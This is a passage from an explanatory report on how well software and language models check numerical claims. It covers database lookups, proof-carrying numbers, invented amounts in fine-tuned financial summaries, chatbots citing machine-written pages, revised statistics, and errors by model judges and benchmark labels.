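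The models could judge the news sites' reliability to some extent. When the researchers asked them to rate a site's reliability before answering again, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. Their answers then depended somewhat more on reliability, but the correlation with the published ratings was still only 0.09. Newer and larger models made better use of true claims than older and smaller ones, but were no better at favoring reliable sources.

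The main experiment resembles a user passing on what they read somewhere, which a model might reasonably give less weight. The researchers therefore told GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini that the source's statement had been verified, or presented it as a search result, and the outcome was similar. However, none of the models ran their own searches, and they saw only one source at a time, so they could not compare several as a careful checker would.

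### Figures from a database

Software that checks numbers against a database of official statistics doesn't have to choose between web pages. Data Commons, a Google project, combines more than 250 billion data points from the United Nations, census bureaus, health agencies and many other public sources. Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Ask*, connected language models to Data Commons in two ways and tested both with 101 questions they wrote themselves. Five of the questions had nothing to do with statistics.

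In the first method, the model answers from memory but writes a short question next to each figure, such as what share of the world's energy is renewable. Other software turns the question into a database query by identifying the statistic, the place and the kind of comparison. The reader then sees the database's figure beside the model's own. The team trained two of Google's open Gemma models to write such questions, using about 400 examples.

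Evaluators judged the figures that came back. For the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, the database's figure was right in 57.7 percent of cases and the model's own in 4.9 percent. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the shares were 58.8 and 16.7 percent. The published percentages are enough to work out how often each was right when the other was wrong:

| | Smaller model (366 figures) | Larger model (114 figures) |
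|---|---|---|
| Only the database's figure right | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Only the model's figure right | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |
| Not accounted for | 7.1% | 7.0% |

The last row probably consists of cases in which the model's question to the database was irrelevant, since the paper gives almost the same percentages for those.

Always trusting the database would help a reader far more often than it hurt, but the reader would still be wrong in about four cases out of ten. Errors in the database were rarely the cause. When it lacked the exact statistic, the query software often returned a related one, so the reader got a real figure for the wrong quantity. Such errors are especially convincing when an official source appears beside them.

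The 4.9 percent does not measure the accuracy of ordinary Gemma models, because the training seems to have made the models state more statistics. Radhakrishnan and colleagues think this made the smaller model more prone to hallucination. People who compared the answers still preferred the version with database figures over the original model's answer, at rates of 62 percent for the smaller model and 76 percent for the larger. The researchers suspect that people like answers that include statistics.

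According to the paper, only 23 to 24 percent of the models' questions to Data Commons got a response. Its tables suggest a higher share. Evaluators judged 366 figures from 793 lookups for the smaller model and 114 from 407 for the larger, which would be 46 and 28 percent if each successful lookup returned one figure. By either count, lookups failed most often because Data Commons didn't have the data. Its coverage is best for the United States and drops steeply for other countries, so it helps least with the places whose figures models recall least accurately.

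The second method fetches the data before the model answers. A small trained model turns the user's question into several database questions, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the resulting tables along with the original question. The tables can make this input very long, averaging 38,000 tokens and reaching 348,000 in a set of sample questions.

When Gemini was given the tables, 98.6 percent of its 210 figures were accurate in one version of the system, and 98.9 percent of 190 were accurate in the other. Without the tables, it gave only 28 figures across all 101 questions, and 39 percent of them were right. But the evaluators checked the figures from the first test against the tables, so the higher percentages measure how accurately the model copied, not whether the tables were right for the questions. The system used statistics from the database in its answers to only 24 to 29 percent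 of the questions.

The model was less reliable when it drew conclusions from the figures. In one version, 72 percent of its inferences were accurate, and in the other, 76 percent. Some of the rest were wrong, such as a list of the top five countries with one missing. Others had no support in the data, as when the model took a median age of 35 as a sign that a place had many young professionals and families. Checking the individual figures would not have caught these errors.

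The experiment was small, and the team writes that its own members did most of the evaluation. It used models from 2024. A current model would probably write better questions and draw better conclusions, but it couldn't supply data that the database lacks.

### Tying a figure to its record

A model can miscopy a figure even when given the right table. A year after the Data Commons experiment, Solatorio's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposed a rule-based way to catch such errors. Solatorio, who works in the World Bank's data group, shows the method in a chat application that gets its figures from a statistical data server.

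The data source returns each figure as a record with an identifier, the statistic, the place, the date, the value, the unit and details such as the version of the dataset. One example is:

(clm_7ef6, GDP growth, Philippines, 2024, 5.7, %)

When the model writes a figure, it is supposed to attach the identifier of its source record. Before anything appears on the screen, a separate program looks up that record and compares its value with the model's figure. If they match, the figure gets a mark that the reader can click or hover over to see the source. If they differ, the reader sees a warning. A figure without an identifier appears without any mark, even if it is correct.

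What counts as a match depends on rules that the application or the data provider sets in advance. The strictest rule requires the same value. Others allow rounding, different ways of writing the same amount (such as "K" for thousands) or a margin of error. With a margin, the figure passes if

|figure − record| ≤ max(δ, ρ × |record|)

and the model has added a word such as "about". Here δ is a fixed allowance and ρ a proportional one. These rules would settle the case from NumPert in which a model treated 330,000 and 300,000 dollars as a minor discrepancy. With δ at zero and ρ at 5 percent, the allowance is 15,000 dollars and the figure fails. At 10 percent, "about 330,000" just passes. The result never depends on how strict the model happens to be that day.

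As written, the rounding rule accepts some wrong figures because it rounds both the displayed figure and the record before comparing them. If the application allows rounding to whole numbers, "6 percent" passes for the Philippines, as it should. But "6.4 percent" would also pass, because 6.4 and the recorded 5.7 both round to 6. Comparing the unrounded displayed figure with the rounded record would prevent this.

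Solatorio proves that a figure can't get the mark unless a record matches it under the rules, and that stricter rules can reduce the number of marked figures but not increase it. Solatorio also proves that a model can't fake a mark by writing "verified" or a check mark in its text, because the display program assigns the marks.

These proofs show that a figure matches a record. Solatorio states that they don't show that the data are true or that the model's reasoning is sound. A record from an outdated edition of a dataset would pass as easily as one from the latest. The rules also don't compare the surrounding words with the record. If the model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7 percent and attached the record for the Philippines, the figure would match and get its mark. A reader who opened the source details could notice the wrong country, but many won't look.

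The method also depends on the model attaching identifiers to its figures. If it leaves them out, most of the figures in an answer will have no mark, and readers may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. Figures that the model calculates, such as the difference between two countries' growth rates, have no record of their own unless the data source supplies one.

The Data Commons results give a rough idea of how much this kind of check could achieve. When Gemini had the tables, it miscopied only about 1 percent of the figures, and the rule would catch those errors. Under the first method, the database's figures were wrong for the claim in roughly 40 percent of cases, mostly because the software had fetched the wrong statistic. The rule would miss these errors, because a model that copied the wrong figure accurately would still earn the mark.

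## Why do some false numbers pass automatic checks?

Some false numbers pass because the checking program compares only the numbers with database records. It can accept the Philippines' growth rate in a sentence about Indonesia. Developers could fix this by making the program compare the country too. Other causes are harder to fix, and most of the remedies are partial.

### Amounts, bare numbers and trends

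Software finds some false statements more easily than others because of how they are written. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, divide unsupported statements in financial summaries into three levels by what it takes to detect them:

- *Overt*: an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". A program can search for currency markers next to digits.
- *Covert but explicit*: an amount without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". A program has to extract the number and look for it in the source.
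- *Covert and implicit*: a claim about a quantity that states no amount, such as "revenue increased". A program has to work out what the sentence means. Unsupported percentages also belong here.

They had three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, summarize the same 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from US companies' annual reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, although some had percentages. One version was the ordinary model. The other two had been *fine-tuned*, meaning trained further on narrower material. One learned from about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and the other also learned from 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculations. The table shows the share of summaries in which Li and Liu's software found each kind of statement.

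| Model | Overt | Covert but explicit | Covert and implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Also trained on questions and calculations | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper reports some of these numbers inconsistently. Its abstract gives 98 percent instead of 90.8, but the appendix count of 218 out of 240 summaries supports 90.8. The appendix also counts 15 overt cases for the ordinary model, or 6.3 percent. These discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison.

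Fine-tuning made the model much more likely to invent currency amounts. On the 120 texts without amounts, the ordinary model added one to a single summary, while the two fine-tuned models did so in 116 and 108 summaries. One of these texts reported that a company's data center revenue had risen 142 percent. The ordinary model's summary included this figure. The summary from the model trained on financial writing omitted it and gave revenue of 1.3 billion dollars, growth of 13 percent and operating cash flow of 1,038 million dollars, none of which were in the text.

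The same invented figures appeared in summaries of unrelated texts. For example, half of the summaries by the model with the most training contained "USD 1011 million". Li and Liu conclude that the models had learned to include revenue, growth and cash flow in a financial summary, and inserted memorized values whether or not the text supplied any. Asking the model repeatedly might also fail to expose such a figure, as it does with other errors that a model makes consistently.

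Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the invented amounts. The ordinary model was the one that rarely invented amounts, yet it came within 1 percent of the right answer on none of the test problems, compared with 32 percent for a version trained only on calculations. The quantity of training doesn't seem to explain them either, because a version trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing had an overt rate of 64.6 percent, lower than the version trained on 1,000. But the version trained on 3,500 often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented figures. These results come from one small model trained mostly on synthetic examples, so they don't show how often commercial financial systems invent amounts.

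Two people labeled a sample of the summaries to test the detection software. Among the cases they agreed on, the software missed 1 of 88 overt cases, 34 of 73 covert explicit ones and 16 of 35 implicit ones. The two people often disagreed about whether the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" counts as a second error, so some of the 34 misses may be less serious because the software may have caught the same figures at the overt level.

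The software also flagged correct statements. At the implicit level, 8 of its 9 false alarms were faithful paraphrases by the ordinary model. Li and Liu attribute most of that model's 17.9 percent to such false alarms and estimate that its true rate is near zero. A reader who took the last column of the table at face value would therefore think the most reliable model was the worst. At the overt level, 6 of 7 false alarms were amounts that the ordinary model had copied correctly.

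The test for implicit claims looks for a word such as "stable" anywhere in the source. A false claim in the summary that debt was stable therefore passes if the word appears in the source's description of profit margins.

Li and Liu recommend measuring each level separately and having people review a sample of the implicit claims. They also suggest checking whether the source contains any amounts. If it has none, software can flag every amount in the summary or give the text to the ordinary model instead. A separate filter would look for figures that recur in more than 10 percent of a model's outputs. They did not test these safeguards, and neither the amount check nor the filter would catch an invented trend described in words.

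### Many pages, one origin

A checker that searches the web may find an invented figure on several pages. The Gouda figure appeared on several websites, and news sites have repeated KPMG's unsupported 55 percent. Agreement between pages is good evidence only if their authors got the figure independently.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a page is four times as likely to give a certain figure if the figure is true as if it is false. Suppose also that, before the search, the figure is as likely to be true as false. Three independent pages raise the odds that it is true to

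4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1

or 98 percent. If two of the pages copied the third without checking, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A program that just counts pages would treat both cases the same.

Language models can also copy invented figures from one another. One model can make up a figure, a website can publish it, and a second model can find the page through search and cite it. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) measured how often chatbots cite machine-written pages, using 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited 26,266 different pages in their answers. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and the AI-text detector Pangram classed 3,056 of those, or 16 percent, as AI-generated. Copilot cited such pages most often, at 27.8 percent, followed by Gemini at 14.7, Perplexity at 9.4 and ChatGPT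 at 7.3.

The true share may be higher. Pangram correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 machine-written ones that the researchers had prepared. It did worse on 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, missing 31 percent of them if all 105 were machine-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos also searched 200 of the pages that Pangram had flagged and found no statements disclosing the use of AI, so readers can't count on a label to identify such pages.

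Blocking a few well-known sites would not solve the problem, because 97 percent of the machine-written pages came from outside the 25 most cited sites. Factually, a site with 28 such pages, describes itself on its home page as an "AI-powered research tool". A chatbot that cites one of these pages may be citing little more than another model's answer.

The audit measured who or what wrote the pages, not whether the pages were accurate or copied from each other. It therefore shows that the conditions for circular evidence exist, but not how often a false figure gains support this way.

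The best remedy, as in manual checking, is to trace the figure to its first source and count that source once, however many pages copied it. This fails when pages don't name their sources. Asking a model to rate a site's reliability before using its figure helped only slightly in the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, and it wouldn't reveal that a reliable newspaper had copied its number from an unreliable page.

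### No single true value

Agencies revise growth rates, so there may be no single correct value to compare a figure with, and a checker's verdict can depend on which edition it finds. In the earlier example, a statistics office first estimates growth at 2.0 percent and later revises it to 2.6. A checker that accepts any answer within 0.3 points of its reference would pass an answer of 2.0 percent if it found the first estimate, but reject it if it found the revision.

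| Model's answer | Compared with the first estimate, 2.0 | Compared with the revision, 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | True | False |
| 2.3% | True | True |
| 2.6% | False | True |

Only 2.3 passes both checks, and the office never published that figure. Each figure it did publish fails one of the checks. A stricter tolerance would reject 2.3, but the checker would still mark one of the real estimates as false.

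Differences between documents cause the same problem in medicine. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, studied software that checks answers against four European guidelines on heart disease, which contain many numerical thresholds. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. The software split each answer into single claims and searched the guidelines for relevant passages, and a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether they contradicted the claim. The researchers repeated the test three times with four ways of searching, then examined all 606 claims that the second model had initially rejected:

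| What the researchers found | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real hallucination | 284 | 47% |
| A mistake by the checking model | 235 | 39% |
| A difference between the guideline and another source | 50 | 8% |
| A mismatch between versions of a guideline | 37 | 6% |

A true/false label would have grouped the last 87 claims with invented ones. A doctor should not rely on an outdated threshold but can find the current one in a newer document, whereas an invented threshold may cast doubt on the rest of the answer. The study covers medical claims of all kinds, so its percentages can't be applied directly to economic statistics.

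Some quantities have no accepted value. Published figures for the internet's size in bytes, for example, differ so widely that a checker could confirm or reject almost any answer, depending on which page it found. When nobody has published a figure, a checker with only the labels "true" and "false" has to count missing evidence as one or the other. Counting it as true lets invented figures pass, but counting it as false rejects correct figures that are obscure.

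Adding verdicts such as "out of date", "not checkable" and "ill-defined" and recording the date, definition and edition with each figure both reduce this problem. But the databases that could supply this information automatically lack many statistics, and in the heart disease study, people sorted the 606 claims by hand.

### Fifty errors in a thousand figures

Even when every figure has a clear true value, most of a checker's flags can be wrong if errors are rare. Suppose a report contains 1,000 figures, 50 of them false. A checker that catches 80 percent of the false figures and wrongly flags 10 percent of the true ones will flag 40 false figures and 95 true ones.

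False figures caught: 0.80 × 50 = 40

True figures flagged: 0.10 × 950 = 95

Precision: 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30 percent

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, and 10 false figures pass. As errors become rarer, precision falls, but so does the number of false figures that pass:

| False figures in 1,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | False figures that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 240 | 160 | 67% | 40 |
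| 50 | 135 | 40 | 30% | 10 |
| 10 | 107 | 8 | 7% | 2 |

False alarms can cause more errors to pass. An editor who finds that 95 of 135 flags are wrong may start to ignore them or choose a setting that produces fewer. Suppose the new setting flags only 2 percent of the true figures but catches only half of the false ones. The editor gets 44 flags, of which 25 are right. Precision rises to 57 percent, but 25 false figures pass instead of 10.

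The error rate among figures that pass can also make a checker look better than it is. In the original example, 10 of the 865 figures that pass are false, or 1.2 percent. But the rate would be only 5 percent even if the checker never flagged anything, because 5 percent of all the figures in the report are false.

In the heart disease study, Masimov and colleagues had a doctor review 100 claims that the software had accepted, without telling the doctor the software's verdict. From this they estimated that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong (95 percent confidence interval, 0.7 to 6.7 percent). Yet a single run of the software found only 36 to 41 percent of the real hallucinations they counted, while three runs together found 71 to 80 percent.

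Running a checker several times is therefore a partial remedy, but it can also produce more false alarms. Suppose the checker in the illustration runs three times and makes its mistakes independently each time. Flagging every figure that any run flags would catch nearly all 50 false ones, but would also flag about 257 true ones. Flagging only the figures that at least two runs flag would catch about 45 false ones and wrongly flag about 27 true ones, so it would both catch more false figures and raise fewer false alarms than a single run.

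Requiring flags from two of three runs catches more errors than a single run only if each run catches more than half of them. If each run caught 40 percent, the two-flag rule would catch 35 percent. The rule also helps less when the runs tend to make the same mistakes.

A careful second check of the 135 flagged figures can remove false alarms, but it can't find the 10 false figures that passed. To estimate how many false figures passed, someone has to check a random sample of unflagged figures, as the doctor did.

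### Errors by the judge and in the test

Many checkers use a language model to give the verdict. Researchers also use language models to label the answers in the tests that measure checkers' accuracy. These models' mistakes can therefore affect both the verdict on a figure and the published accuracy of a checker.

In the heart disease study, the checking model was wrong in 235 of its 606 rejections. When Masimov and colleagues had a different model judge 906 of the decisions again, the two models agreed on 74 percent. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.505. These two results imply that the models would have agreed on about 48 percent of the decisions by chance.

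A wrong rejection can also introduce a new error. The system in that study automatically rewrote the claims it had rejected. This reduced real errors in the final answers to 1.7 percent, but 35 percent of the remaining real errors came from the rewriting.

A model judge's verdicts depend heavily on its instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of seven model judges, under different instructions, with human labels for 900 answers. The answers came from three small models responding to general knowledge questions, each of which had a short reference answer. Under one instruction, the judge had to reject anything that the reference answer did not support. Under another, it had to reject only contradictions and false specific details.

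The difference matters when an answer adds a correct detail. If the reference answer is "1998" and the model answers "1 October 1998", the first instruction can lead a judge to reject the answer even if the full date is right. The table gives the combined results for two of the judges. Human labelers marked 499 answers right and 401 wrong.

| Judge | Instruction | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
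|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Reject anything unsupported | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Reject only contradictions and false details | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reject anything unsupported | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reject only contradictions and false details | 54 | 58 |

Under the first instruction, GPT-5.4 rejected 76 percent of the right answers and Claude rejected 17 percent. The second instruction cut total errors from 385 to 123 for GPT-5.4 and from 127 to 112 for Claude, but it also made both judges accept more wrong answers. A developer who changed the instruction to reduce false alarms would let more false statements through.

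The first instruction suits summaries, which should contain only what the source supports. Valjakka and colleagues object to using it in tests meant to measure whether answers are true.

Some tests save computation by comparing wording instead of meaning. ROUGE-L, a common measure of this kind, scores the overlap between an answer and the reference. In the main version of the experiment, it accepted 195 of the 401 wrong answers. Such measures are especially weak at catching wrong numbers, because a sentence with one wrong digit can match the correct sentence in every other word.

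Judges also made mistakes on questions about news events. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) compared two model judges with a person on 200 answers. DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with the person on 11.5 percent of them and GPT-4o on 9 percent. Both models were stricter than the person overall, but the published shares imply that DeepSeek-V3 accepted 6 answers the person had rejected, and GPT-4o accepted 5.

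Wrong labels distort the measured accuracy of a checker. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, a checker that is right with probability *A* will seem to have an accuracy of

A × (1 − e) + (1 − A) × e

If 15 percent of the labels are wrong at random, a checker that is right 95 percent of the time will appear to be right only 81.5 percent of the time. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested detectors with 15 percent of the labels wrong and found that random errors made the detectors look worse than they were. Errors by human or model labelers affected the scores less, possibly because most were in hard cases where the detectors also made mistakes. In the worst case, the checker makes the same errors as the labels. If one model both labels the test and checks the answers, a false number that it accepts both times counts as a success.

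Valjakka and colleagues recommend stating which standard the labels follow and first comparing the automatic judge with people on a small sample. *HIVE* (2026), a study of another detection method, reports such a comparison for 120 automatic labels. The judge was right 92.5 percent of the time about whether an answer was correct, but only 78.3 percent of the time about the type of hallucination. The human reviewers agreed with each other on 94 percent of the correctness labels and 83 percent of the type labels, so even a sample checked by people leaves some doubt about what kind of error a model has made.
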